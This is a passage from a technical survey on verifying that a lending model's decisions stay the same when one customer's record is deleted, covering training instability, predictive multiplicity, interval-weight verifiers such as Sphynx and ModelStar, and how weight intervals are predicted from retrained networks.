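The lender keeps its data order and leaves a gap where the deleted record was, which disturbs training much less than a reshuffle does. But even a very small disturbance is enough to make two training runs diverge. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with every source of randomness fixed, then repeated the run after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and by 10.42 after three. Both networks finished at about 90% accuracy.

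They went on to train 100 networks for each source of variation and counted how often two of them gave a test image different labels:

| What varied between runs | Average disagreement |
|---|---|
| One bit of one initial weight | 10.6% |
| All initial weights | 10.7% |
| Order of the training data | 10.6% |
| Low-level operations on the graphics processor | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 10.7% |

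The sources of variation have nearly the same effect because training amplifies any difference in the weights, whatever caused it. On ImageNet, changing one bit produced 20.6% disagreement, and all sources together produced 20.7%. The effect was much weaker on MNIST, where the figures were 0.30% and 0.56%. For linear models, changing one bit altered no test predictions, and the weights stayed close throughout training, as expected from convex theory. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

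Kwok and colleagues measured when in training this sensitivity is greatest. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen step, made a copy, shifted the copy's weights slightly and finished training both with identical randomness. They then measured the barrier between the finished networks in training loss instead of error. At the very start of training, altering a single weight reliably produced a large barrier. The same shift 0.5% of the way through training produced a much smaller one. Halfway through, only shifts of about 10% of the scale of the initial weights had any effect.

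Matching neurons between the two runs did not lower these barriers, which suggests that the runs had learned different functions, although a better matching might have lowered them. The distance between the weights didn't grow exponentially, which agrees with measurements by Hardt and colleagues, but even slow growth can leave the weights far apart by the end of training.

None of these experiments deleted a record, but deleting one has much the same effect as one of these shifts. At the first step that would have used the record, the weights change by a fraction of one gradient step, which is usually far more than one bit. That step nearly always comes early in training. In Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20 runs, one pass through the 50,000 training images took about 390 of 63,000 steps, so every image had been used within the first 0.6% of training.

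Kwok and colleagues found that training was less sensitive with larger batches or a longer warm-up, the opening period in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Making the network wider and shallower improved stability more than any other single change, which is consistent with the theory of very wide networks. Combining that network with a warm-up ten times as long helped further but did not remove the barrier for shifts at the start of training. Weight decay made training less stable, although it pulls runs together in the distance recursion. Kwok and colleagues suspect that weight decay affects how sharply the loss curves.

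It is less clear how far into training randomness can still make networks diverge. When Summers and Dinneen introduced randomness only after 50 of their 500 epochs, final accuracies varied almost as much as when it was present from the start. Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20, however, was already stable after 3% of training. The two studies used different set-ups and measurements. Two networks with no barrier between them can still label individual images differently, so a low barrier is weak evidence that they will treat any one applicant the same way.

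### Hardware

The graphics-processor effect in the table complicates any proof that treats training as a function. A computer rounds after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the terms, and a processor that adds many terms in parallel may use a different order each time. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. The lender cannot control the effect with a seed and can only switch it off, which slows those operations by about 15% in cuDNN, the library they tested.

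If the lender leaves it on, the same data and seed produce a different network each time. A proof about $M(D')$ doesn't cover the network that the next run produces unless the enclosure also allows for rounding.

Randomness in training also makes the effect of a deletion harder to measure. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that a leave-one-out comparison assumes deterministic training. Otherwise, one has to average over many runs to separate the effect of the deletion from chance. Estimating one record's effect to within $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ training runs, and covering all $n$ records takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$. For 30,000 records and $\sigma=0.01$, that is 300 million runs, ignoring constants.

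### Predictive multiplicity

Applicants never see the weights, only the decisions. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, study how much decisions can vary between models of nearly equal accuracy. They start from a baseline model $h_0$ and collect the set $S$ of all models of the same type whose training error exceeds that of $h_0$ by at most $\epsilon$. Predictive multiplicity means that some model in $S$ gives some person in the dataset a different prediction from $h_0$. Two numbers describe how severe it is:

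$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in S}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if a single competing model replaced the original.

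Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference between discrepancy and ambiguity with 100 data points, 25 at each corner of a square. Two diagonally opposite corners are positive and the other two negative. No straight line separates them, and the best linear classifiers each get one corner wrong. There are four of these, one for each corner. Any two of them disagree on the two corners that one or the other gets wrong, so the discrepancy is 50%. Every corner is misclassified by one of the four, so the ambiguity is 100%.

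When there are only two labels, two models disagree exactly where one is right and the other is wrong, so discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error plus $\epsilon$. The example reaches this limit, at 50%, so the bound cannot be improved in general. The bound doesn't apply to ambiguity, which adds up the conflicts from many models.

On the COMPAS dataset, which concerns whether defendants reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a linear classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for over 17% of people. The ambiguity was 44%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to risk estimates, which matter if a lender uses them to set interest rates, not just to approve or refuse loans.

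### Leaving one person out

The set $S$ contains every nearly optimal model, including many that the lender's training procedure would never produce. If we replace $S$ with the leave-one-out family, ambiguity measures the share of applicants whose decision depends on some customer's record, which is the number the lender needs. For those applicants, LDCP fails at the current label, so no method can prove that it holds.

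*Leave-one-out Unfairness* estimates this share. Black and Fredrikson define the unfairness for a person $x$ as the largest change in the probability of any label when one training example is removed. With deterministic training, the unfairness is either 0 or 1, and its average over people is the ambiguity of the family. They trained networks on five datasets and removed randomly chosen examples one at a time, 100 from each of four datasets and 50 from the fifth. Each removal changed at least one prediction. About 7% of people in a German credit dataset and about 10% in the census data had their prediction changed by at least one removal. Since 100 removals are a small part of the census family, the figure for the whole family can only be higher.

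A face-matching task gave by far the highest figure, 77% after only 50 removals. Training still drew pairs of faces at random, so some of the changes may not be due to the removals.

More data did not obviously help, since a set of 60,000 clothing images gave about the same figure as the credit data, which had 800 training examples. Linear models were much more consistent on most of the datasets, and their predictions that changed were mostly ones made with little confidence. Retraining the deep networks sometimes reversed predictions made with confidence above 0.9, so a high score does not show that an applicant's prediction would stay the same.

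Adversarial training, in which the training examples include inputs altered to cause mistakes, is a standard way to achieve the local robustness that LDCP requires. But in Black and Fredrikson's experiments, it roughly doubled the share of people affected by a removal on most datasets and nearly tripled it on the credit data, which is the most troubling result for LDCP. Randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over noisy copies of the input, usually changed the share by less than one percentage point.

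Black and Fredrikson also found that varying the seed 100 times affected more predictions than the removals did for the clothing images and the credit data, but fewer for the census data and a set of brain recordings. One would expect this if most of the instability comes from training itself, as Summers and Dinneen argue.

### Different weights and similar decisions

The most recent evidence is more encouraging, though it comes from linear models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) used records of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons to build scoring models. These models add up whole-number points for each characteristic. The paper collected 78 models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between demographic groups. The points varied widely between models, but two models chosen at random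 gave the same prediction for 91% of people in the test set.

Accuracy alone guarantees much less agreement. Singh and Castillo derive a lower bound on average agreement, which is only 57% for 78 models that are each wrong about 30% of people. Real agreement was higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes. Rules imposed on all the models, such as that progress in rehabilitation never raises a score, may also have kept them similar. Even so, all 78 agreed on only about 70% of people, leaving an ambiguity of about 30%. The disagreements were concentrated near the decision boundary.

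Robustness also carries over between networks to some extent. Bosman, Berger and colleagues compared 12 MNIST networks that researchers often use to test verifiers in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For each image and network, they estimated the critical $\varepsilon$, the largest change to the image under which the network provably keeps the correct label. Images that were robust for one network tended to be robust for the others, and this pattern was clearer for training images than for test images. But some images that one network misclassified after a small change needed a much larger change before another network misclassified them.

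At a given input, LDCP holds for changes up to the smallest critical $\varepsilon$ among the networks in the family. A strong correlation helps us guess which applicants are worth trying to verify, but it does not bound that smallest value.

### Which families suit a weight enclosure

How close two networks' weights are does not determine whether they make the same decisions. The lender's network from earlier approves when $w_1\times\text{income}-w_2\times\text{debt}+0.5$ is at least zero, with $w_1=w_2=1$. An applicant with income 1 and debt 1.5 scores exactly 0 and is approved. Raising $w_2$ to 1.001 lowers the score to −0.0015, which is a refusal. Multiplying both weights and the constant by 100 changes them far more but leaves every decision the same.

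For a proof using an enclosure to succeed, the weights must move only a little compared with the applicant's margin. An applicant with income 1 and debt 0.5 scores 1. If the constant stays fixed, the weights have to move by at least $1/\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}\approx0.89$ before that decision can change. Networks with hidden layers have no such simple formula, but whether a proof succeeds depends on the same comparison.

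Linear models with a convex loss suit this approach best, provided that the seed and the data order are fixed. Small networks on easy data are the next most promising, judging by the MNIST results. Networks trained from different seeds are poor candidates even when they make the same predictions. If there are only a few, verifying each one separately is simpler.

It is doubtful that verifying a box of weights will work for deep networks trained from random initial weights, even with a fixed seed. If deleting training data leaves a high loss barrier between two networks in the family, any box that contains the whole family also contains a network that performs badly, and tighter bounds on the weights cannot exclude it.

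Fine-tuning, which starts from an already trained network, partly avoids this problem. Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. The lender could train first on records that nobody can ask it to erase, and use customers' records only in a final stage. Every network in the family would then share the sensitive early period. More pre-training doesn't always help, though. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a language model called MultiBERT on two of their tasks, the checkpoint with the most pre-training produced the largest barriers.

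## How is a property proved when each weight is known only up to an interval?

Suppose the lender has a box that contains every network in its leave-one-out family. It either predicted the box from a sample of retrained networks or computed it from the training steps. The lender wants to prove that every network in the box approves a certain applicant. The box contains infinitely many networks, so the lender can't run them one by one. But a network only multiplies, adds and replaces negative values with zero, and all three operations also work on intervals.

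### A small example

Reshef and colleagues illustrate hyper-networks with a neuron that has one weight in $[1,3]$, another in $[1,2]$ and a bias of 1. For an applicant whose two features are both 0.5, the neuron's pre-activation (its sum before the ReLU) is lowest when both weights are at their lower limits, because the features are positive. This lowest value is $0.5+0.5+1=2$. The highest value, with both weights at their upper limits, is $1.5+1+1=3.5$. The ReLU leaves the interval $[2,3.5]$ unchanged.

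To get a decision, add a second neuron with weights in $[-2,-1]$ and $[1,2]$ and no bias. The score multiplies the first neuron's output by a weight in $[1,2]$ and the second's by a weight in $[-2,-1]$, then adds the two products and a constant of −0.5. The lender approves if the score is at least zero. Here is the calculation for this applicant and for another, whose features are 0 and 0.5:

| | Features (0.5, 0.5) | Features (0, 0.5) |
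|---|---|---|
| First neuron, after ReLU | [2, 3.5] | [1.5, 2] |
| Second neuron, before ReLU | [−0.5, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] |
| Second neuron, after ReLU | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] |
| Score | [0.5, 6.5] | [−1, 3] |

For the applicant at (0.5, 0.5), the lowest score is $1\times2-2\times0.5-0.5=0.5$, so every network in the box approves. For the applicant at (0, 0.5), the lowest score is $1\times1.5-2\times1-0.5=-1$, so the proof fails.

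That failure reflects an actual network in the box that refuses the applicant at (0, 0.5). With one hidden layer and a single fixed input, each weight is used only once in the calculation, so all the weights can take their worst values together and the score interval is exact. This no longer holds when the network has a second hidden layer or the neighbourhood contains more than one input.

### Interval propagation

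Repeating the calculation layer by layer is called interval propagation. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) report in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* that interval versions of matrix operations take at most four times as much computation as the ordinary ones, so the method is practical even for large networks.

How quickly the intervals widen is easier to see if we write each one as a centre and a radius. Let a layer's weights be $W+E$, where $W$ holds the centres and no entry of $E$ exceeds the matching entry of $R$ in size. Let the activations coming in be $z+e$, with $|e|\le r_{k-1}$. Then

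$$(W+E)(z+e)=Wz+We+E(z+e)$$

The last two terms are the error. A ReLU never widens an interval, so if the biases have radius $r_b$, the radius after layer $k$ satisfies

$$r_k\le|W|\,r_{k-1}+R\,\big(|z|+r_{k-1}\big)+r_b$$

where the absolute values apply entry by entry. The term $|W|\,r_{k-1}$ is uncertainty inherited from earlier layers, and the rest comes from this layer's own weights and biases.

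The recursion is simple but loses some precision. In the output layer of the small example, it bounds the score at (0.5, 0.5) between −0.25 and 6.75, which no longer proves the property. A verifier should therefore multiply the end points, as in the table, though the recursion is still good for estimates.

Consider a network with $m$ inputs and $m$ neurons in every layer. Let each weight have a centre of $\pm1/\sqrt m$, which roughly preserves the size of the activations from layer to layer, and a radius of $\rho$. If the activations are about 1 and the biases are exact, the recursion becomes

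$$r_k=\sqrt m\,r_{k-1}+m\rho\,(1+r_{k-1}),\qquad r_0=0$$

With $\rho=0.001$, about half the radius that the convex bound gave in the earlier example of 30,000 records, the activation radii are:

| Neurons per layer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 11 | 114 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 8.6 | 175 | 3,570 |

An interval of ±11 gives almost no information about an activation whose size is about 1. Each extra layer multiplies the radius by at least $\sqrt m$, so making the network four times as wide doubles this minimum factor. With 100 neurons per layer, keeping the radius below 1 at the fourth layer would require weight intervals of about ±0.000009.

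Real networks fare somewhat better because the ReLU outputs exactly zero when a neuron's whole interval is negative, and removes the negative part of an interval that crosses zero. However, Sosnin and colleagues cite findings that interval bounds, and the tighter linear bounds discussed below, tend to weaken exponentially as networks get deeper.

Much of this growth occurs because interval propagation bounds each neuron separately, even though neurons share inputs. Suppose two neurons both copy an activation that lies in $[2,3.5]$, and the score subtracts one copy from the other. The score is always 0, but interval propagation includes the case where one copy is 3.5 and the other is 2, so it returns $[-1.5,1.5]$.

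### Encoding the whole box as a linear program

More precise verifiers keep each activation as an unknown and let a solver search for a violation. For a single ReLU network, researchers can state the problem exactly as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. The weights are plain numbers, so a pre-activation $\hat x=Wx+b$ is linear in $x$. Each ReLU whose pre-activation ranges over $[l,u]$, with $l<0<u$, needs a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1, and four constraints on its output $h$:

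$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge\hat x,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le\hat x-l(1-a)$$

With $a=1$ these force $h=\hat x$, and with $a=0$ they force $h=0$. A ReLU whose pre-activation can't change sign needs no such variable.

In a hyper-network the weights are also unknowns, so multiplying a weight by an activation makes the constraint quadratic and much harder for a solver. Replacing each product with a new variable that has fixed limits is too imprecise, because it drops the link between the product and its factors. If a weight lies in $[1,3]$ and its input in $[0,1]$, the product lies in $[0,3]$. The solver could then assign 0.1 to the input and 3 to the product, although the largest product possible at that input is 0.3.

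Sphynx, the verifier of Reshef and colleagues, avoids products by using the fact that, when an input is non-negative, raising its weight can only raise the sum. For $x\ge0$ this gives

$$l_W\,x+l_b\;\le\;\hat x\;\le\;u_W\,x+u_b$$

where $l_W$, $u_W$, $l_b$ and $u_b$ hold the limits of the weights and biases. These are numbers, so both constraints are linear in $x$. For the first neuron in the small example they read $x_1+x_2+1\le\hat x\le3x_1+2x_2+1$.

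The linear program improves on interval propagation once the neighbourhood contains more than one applicant. Suppose the lender wants to cover everyone whose features both lie between 0.43 and 0.57. Interval propagation gives the first neuron a minimum of 1.86, when both features are 0.43, and the second a maximum of 0.71, when the features are 0.43 and 0.57. The lowest score is then $1.86-2\times0.71-0.5=-0.06$, and the proof fails. But these two bounds use different values of the second feature, and no applicant can have both. The linear program uses the same features for both neurons and finds a true minimum of 0.08, at (0.43, 0.57), so all the networks in the box approve everyone in the neighbourhood.

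Reshef and colleagues prove that this encoding is sound, and also complete as long as every input to a weighted sum is non-negative. For any non-negative $x$, as a neuron's weights and bias increase together from their lower limits to their upper ones, its pre-activation $\hat x$ passes through every value between its two limits, so some setting in the box produces each value exactly. No other neuron uses those weights, so the same argument applies to each neuron in turn. Any solution of the linear program therefore describes an actual network in the box, running on an actual input in the neighbourhood, so the verifier is complete for the box, though not for the leave-one-out family inside it.

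ReLU outputs are never negative, so the condition concerns only the network's own inputs, and the lender can meet it by scaling every feature to between 0 and 1 before training. With negative inputs the plain constraints would be unsound. A weight in $[1,3]$ and an input of −0.5 would give $-0.5\le\hat x\le-1.5$, which no number satisfies, and a solver that finds no solution concludes that there is no violation. If $l_x$ is a lower limit on the inputs, the remedy is to subtract the penalty

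$$(u_W-l_W)\max(0,-l_x)$$

from the lower bound and add it to the upper one. For an input that can be as low as −0.5, the penalty is $2\times0.5=1$. At $x=-0.5$ the bounds become −1.5 and −0.5, which is exactly right. At $x=0.5$ they become −0.5 and 2.5, although the product really lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The looseness arises because the derivation splits $Wx$ into $W(x-l_x)$ and $Wl_x$ and bounds the two parts separately, as if they used different weights. Networks with leaky ReLUs, whose outputs can be slightly negative, pay this penalty in every layer.

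Solving the program takes about as long as verifying one ordinary network of the same size. The worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs whose pre-activation can change sign, and wider weight intervals usually increase that number. Sphynx took 0.35 to 1.19 seconds per neighbourhood on networks with two hidden layers of 50 or 100 neurons, or four hidden layers of 50.

### Linear bounds with interval weights

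Larger networks need something cheaper. For an ordinary network, an algorithm called CROWN replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. If the pre-activation lies in $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$, then

$$\lambda\hat x\;\le\;\max(0,\hat x)\;\le\;\frac{u(\hat x-l)}{u-l}$$

for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. CROWN starts from the score and substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs that bounds the score.

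Sosnin and colleagues extend CROWN to networks with interval weights. The coefficients in the linear functions become intervals, and interval arithmetic turns the final expression into a numerical bound. In the example of two neurons that copy the same activation, let each copying weight lie in $[0.9,1.1]$. Interval propagation puts both copies in $[1.8,3.85]$ and their difference in $[-2.05,2.05]$. The extended CROWN works backwards from the difference and gives the shared activation a single coefficient, $[0.9,1.1]-[0.9,1.1]=[-0.2,0.2]$. Multiplying this by the activation's range, $[2,3.5]$, gives $[-0.7,0.7]$, which is the true range of the difference.

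Working backwards can also loosen the bounds, because the result of multiplying several interval matrices depends on which matrices are multiplied first. Suppose a neuron computes $x_1-x_2$ and its output is multiplied by a weight in $[0.9,1.1]$. At $x=(1,0.9)$ the neuron outputs 0.1, so the product lies in $[0.09,0.11]$. Multiplying the weights together first gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ separate coefficients, in $[0.9,1.1]$ and $[-1.1,-0.9]$. The range then widens to $[-0.09,0.29]$, because the coefficients are treated as independent even though both contain the same uncertain weight.

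Sosnin and colleagues found in their experiments that the extended CROWN gave tighter results for deeper networks, while interval propagation sometimes gave tighter results for shallow, wide ones. They compute both and keep the tighter limit for each value. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, the computation grows as $m^2n^3$ for CROWN and $mn^2$ for interval propagation. Ignoring constants, CROWN therefore needs 400 times as much computation for four layers of 100 neurons.

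With several classes, they certify a label if the lower limit of its score is at least the upper limit of every other class's score. This check is quick, but it ignores the fact that the scores share activations and often rise or fall together. Bounding the difference between two scores directly would keep that information.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method. An attacker who can disturb a computer's memory may flip a bit in a stored weight, and the interval covers every value the weight could then take. The method extends DeepPoly, which resembles CROWN, and treats an uncertain weight and the ReLU before it as one function. Suppose the ReLU's output $h$ lies between the lines $a$ and $A$, and the weight $w$ lies in $[w_l,w_u]$. The product $wh$ then lies between $w_l\,a$ and $w_u\,A$ if the weight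 can't be negative, and between $w_l\,A$ and $w_u\,A$ if it can have either sign.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an 8-bit weight of 85 becomes −43 when its sign bit flips. A single flip can produce eight values, from −43 to 117, but the interval between them contains 161 whole numbers. To limit these extra values, they divide large intervals into smaller ones, and they use an exact MILP for any weight where the linear bounds cannot prove the property. The linear analysis ran up to 30 times faster than checking each altered network separately, and it proved some cases that the separate checks with DeepPoly could not. The networks had up to 5,120 hidden neurons, far more than those that Sphynx handled, but by default only one weight or bias varied at a time, whereas retraining changes all of them.

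To make Sphynx faster, Reshef and colleagues tried extending two linear-bound methods, interval analysis and DeepPoly, to hyper-networks. The methods' loose bounds, combined with the looseness of the hyper-network itself, produced too few proofs.

### How far the weights may move

A verifier can also fix the input and compute how far the weights can move before the label might change. This gives the lender a certified radius for each applicant. If every weight interval fits within that radius of the current network's weights, the applicant's decision cannot change. The lender can later compare new intervals with the same radius without running the verifier again.

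*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviews two earlier approaches to guarantees that hold when weights change. Weng and colleagues used linear bounds like CROWN's to derive a lower limit on the tolerable change, and Tsai and colleagues bounded how much a given change could reduce the gap between two classes' scores. The usual motivation is faulty or imprecise hardware that alters stored weights, but the mathematics doesn't depend on why a weight changed.

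ModelStar follows sets of possible activations through the network. It describes each one as a star set, which consists of all the points

$$c+\sum_j\alpha_jv_j$$

where $c$ is a central point, the $v_j$ are fixed directions, and the $\alpha_j$ are numbers that satisfy some linear constraints. For a fixed input, the first layer with uncertain weights fits this form exactly. The neuron from the small example has central weights 2 and 1.5, so at (0.5, 0.5) its pre-activation is

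$$2.75+0.5\alpha_1+0.5\alpha_2,\qquad|\alpha_1|\le1,\quad|\alpha_2|\le0.5$$

which again gives $[2,3.5]$. In a fully connected layer, ModelStar can merge all the variables belonging to one neuron without losing anything, because each weight feeds only that neuron. This matters when a layer has a hundred million weights and a few thousand neurons.

If a later layer also has uncertain weights, its output again contains products of two unknowns. ModelStar then encloses these products in a box, which keeps the set linear but makes it too large. In the experiments, the ReLUs enlarged it further. Finally, ModelStar uses linear programming to check whether the set of possible outputs contains one with the wrong label.

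Zubair and colleagues compared ModelStar with the other approaches on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 neurons. They measured changes relative to a layer's weight range, the difference between its largest and smallest weights. When every weight in the first layer could move by 0.03% of that range, ModelStar certified 189 of 200 images, while Weng and colleagues' method certified 52. Zubair and colleagues reimplemented the older method because its code was no longer available. When two neighbouring layers varied at once, ModelStar certified all 200 images and the older method certified none at some sizes of change.

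They also tested VGG19, a convolutional ImageNet classifier whose first fully connected layer has about 103 million weights. When that layer's weights could change by up to 0.01% of their range, ModelStar certified 15 of 20 images and the older method certified 8. At 1%, ModelStar took two hours per image on average. For a smaller convolutional network trained on MNIST, it certified all 20 test images with changes of up to 0.5% in the first layer, but only up to about 0.03% in the fifth. Zubair and colleagues attribute most of this drop to merging variables, which isn't exact for convolutional layers because each weight feeds many neurons.

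These changes are very small. If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, then 0.03% of the range is ±0.0003. The experiments also varied only one or two layers at a time and used single inputs. For ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, Zubair and colleagues replaced the range of inputs in each safety property with its midpoint. None of these experiments tested anything like a box around retrained networks, in which every layer varies.

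The tests differ so much in what they allow to vary that network size alone is misleading:

| Work | What varied at once | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reshef and colleagues | Every weight and bias | Two hidden layers of 100 neurons, or four of 50 |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Weights and biases of the dense layers | Steering network with four convolutional layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | One weight or bias | 5,120 hidden neurons |
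| Zubair and colleagues | All weights in one fully connected layer | VGG19, with 19 layers |

### Several boxes instead of one

Verifiers of Bayesian neural networks also have to handle uncertain weights, because these networks have a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting. Sosnin and colleagues cite work on such networks by Wicker and colleagues (2020). If a property holds throughout a region of weights, a network drawn from the distribution has the property with at least that region's probability. The probabilities of several such regions can be added if the regions don't overlap.

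The lender could borrow the idea of using several boxes. If its family of networks forms two tight clusters, two small boxes would leave out the weights between them, which a single box around both would include. Proving the property for each small box would then cover the family, but it is hard to show that every network in the family that nobody has trained lies in one of the two.

### What a box leaves out

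As in the earlier loan example, a box also contains combinations of weights that retraining never produces, and including them can loosen the bound more as the number of weights grows. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 features, all equal to 1, and deleting a record moves each weight up or down by 0.0001. If the directions are unrelated, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times0.0001=0.01$. But the box also contains the model in which every weight moves down, which lowers the score by 1. To prove with the box that an approval survives, the lender needs a margin of 1, about a hundred times the typical change in score.

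Reshef and colleagues found that in 5.5% of the neighbourhoods they tested, LDCP held but Sphynx could not prove it. Because their inputs lay between 0 and 1 and the networks used ReLUs, the verifier was complete, so these failures must come from the box. Some may be due to intervals wider than the family required, and the rest would remain even with the tightest possible intervals.

A set that recorded how the weights move together would avoid some of this loss. In the loan example, where each weight could be anywhere from 1 to 2, the proof failed for an applicant with income 1 and debt 1. If both weights instead equal $1+\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the score is $(1+\alpha)-(1+\alpha)+0.5=0.5$ for every $\alpha$, and the proof succeeds. ModelStar can represent such a set because it allows one variable to affect several weights in the same layer, although in the experiments every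 weight had its own variable.

There is no reliable way to find such relations for a network trained over thousands of steps. Reshef and colleagues considered tracking them but decided against it. The weights depend on one another through the whole sequence of training steps, and the researchers expected any function simple enough to describe this dependence to be too inaccurate to help.

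## Can the weight intervals be predicted from a sample of retrained networks?

The surest way to find the weight intervals of a leave-one-out family is to train every network in it and record the lowest and highest value of each weight. Reshef and colleagues trained whole families to test their method. On Adult, a dataset of US census records, each family has 32,562 networks, and training them all took 45 to 52 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly five seconds per network. Checking one neighbourhood in every network took up to 5.2 hours more.

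Sphynx needs only 1,464 to 2,724 trained networks to predict the intervals, and it then verifies the resulting box once with the MILP encoding.

### The observed range is too narrow

Suppose the lender trains $K$ networks, each without one randomly chosen record, and sets each weight's interval from the smallest to the largest value observed. Another network trained the same way is no more likely than the first $K$ to have the smallest or largest value of a given weight. Its value for that weight therefore falls outside the interval with probability at most $2/(K+1)$, or about 0.1% when $K=2{,}024$.

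That would be good enough for one weight, but a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 10,000 weights between those layers alone. On average, up to ten of them would fall outside their intervals in each new network, and one is enough to put the network outside the box. For this network on Adult, the box of observed ranges contained only 55% of the family. This is still more than would be expected with ten misses per network, probably because omitting an influential record shifts many weights at once while omitting an ordinary one shifts none of them far, so the misses are concentrated in some of the networks.

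The missing values were also far outside the observed ranges, which would have had to grow by an average of 7.2 times their own width to cover the whole family.

### From a sample to an interval

Sphynx therefore extrapolates from the sample, one weight at a time. It first normalises the weight's observed values $w_1,\dots,w_K$ by subtracting their median and dividing by $\Delta$, their average distance from the median. This makes weights with different centres and scales comparable.

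The normalised values may still be skewed, with a longer tail on one side. Sphynx reduces the skew with the Yeo-Johnson transformation:

$$T_\lambda(z)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(1+z)^\lambda-1}{\lambda}&z\ge0\\[2ex]-\dfrac{(1-z)^{2-\lambda}-1}{2-\lambda}&z<0\end{cases}$$

Logarithms replace the fractions where a denominator would be zero. Setting $\lambda=1$ leaves the values unchanged, while a smaller $\lambda$ compresses large positive values and stretches negative ones. Sphynx chooses $\lambda$ by maximum likelihood but keeps it between 0 and 2, because outside that range the transformed values have an upper or lower bound that would artificially limit the predicted extremes.

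Kernel density estimation then places a small bump on each transformed value $y_i$ and averages the bumps into a smooth distribution. Sphynx uses the Laplace bump, $\tfrac12e^{-|x|}$, because its heavy tails allow for values that the sample missed. The width $h$ of the bumps is the average distance of the $y_i$ from their median. Reshef and colleagues rejected the usual way of choosing $h$, which minimises the error in the estimated distribution, because it makes the intervals too small.

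Sphynx then cuts off an equal, very small probability in each tail. How small depends on the error budget $q$, the accepted probability that the box misses an unseen network, which Reshef and colleagues set to 0.1. With $m$ weights and biases, each interval may miss with probability $q/m$. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, however the weights depend on one another, so the total stays within $q$. The upper limit works out as

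$$u=h\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{y_i/h}\Big)+h\log\frac mq$$

and the lower limit is its mirror image.

Splitting the budget across more weights increases the last term only slowly. The term is $2.3h$ for a single weight and $11.5h$ for 10,000, and each further tenfold increase in the number of weights adds $2.3h$. The formula also places $u$ at least $h\log\big(m/(qK)\big)$ beyond the largest observed value. This margin is $3.9h$ for 10,000 weights and 2,024 networks.

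Finally, Sphynx reverses the transformation and the normalisation. If $\lambda=0.5$ and the limits are ±12, reversing the transformation turns them into −6.1 and 48, in units of $\Delta$. So a weight whose observed values have a long upper tail gets an interval that extends much further up than down.

Sphynx repeats this process in rounds, adding 400 networks each time. After each round, it compares every interval with its version from the previous round using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of the length covered by either interval that is not covered by both. It stops once at least 90% of the intervals have a distance of 0.1 or less.

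Reshef and colleagues tested what each step contributes by removing it, again for the network with two layers of 100 neurons on Adult:

| Method | Intervals covering the whole family | Extra width needed | Times too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed minimum and maximum | 19.6% | 7.20 | 1 |
| Density estimate only | 55.3% | 5.42 | 1.12 |
| No normalisation | 22.9% | 0.0000015 | 299,539 |
| Gaussian instead of density estimate | 48.1% | 2.13 | 1.62 |
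| All steps | 70.6% | 2.49 | 2.80 |

The extra width is a multiple of the predicted interval's width, averaged over all weights. The full method covers the most weights, but its intervals are nearly three times as wide as they need to be, which makes the later proof harder.

The 19.6% in the first row is surprisingly high. If all 32,562 values of a weight were different, a random sample of 2,024 would contain both the lowest and the highest only 0.4% of the time. Many weights probably have the same value in most of the networks, as happens when a neuron never switches on during training. Any method can easily cover those weights.

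### Cost and accuracy

The evaluation used two more datasets, Bank, which covers a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, and Credit, which covers credit card clients in Taiwan, some of whom defaulted. On each dataset, Reshef and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons (2×50), two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and four hidden layers of 50 neurons. Every run used the same random seed and lasted ten epochs, with batches of 1,024 examples and a learning rate of 0.1. Training on Adult therefore took only 320 steps.

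| Dataset and network | Networks in family | Trained by Sphynx | Training hours, family / Sphynx | Hours to check one neighbourhood in whole family | Family in box, observed range / Sphynx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult 2×50 | 32,562 | 2,436 | 44.6 / 3.3 | 2.73 | 77.0% / 94.6% |
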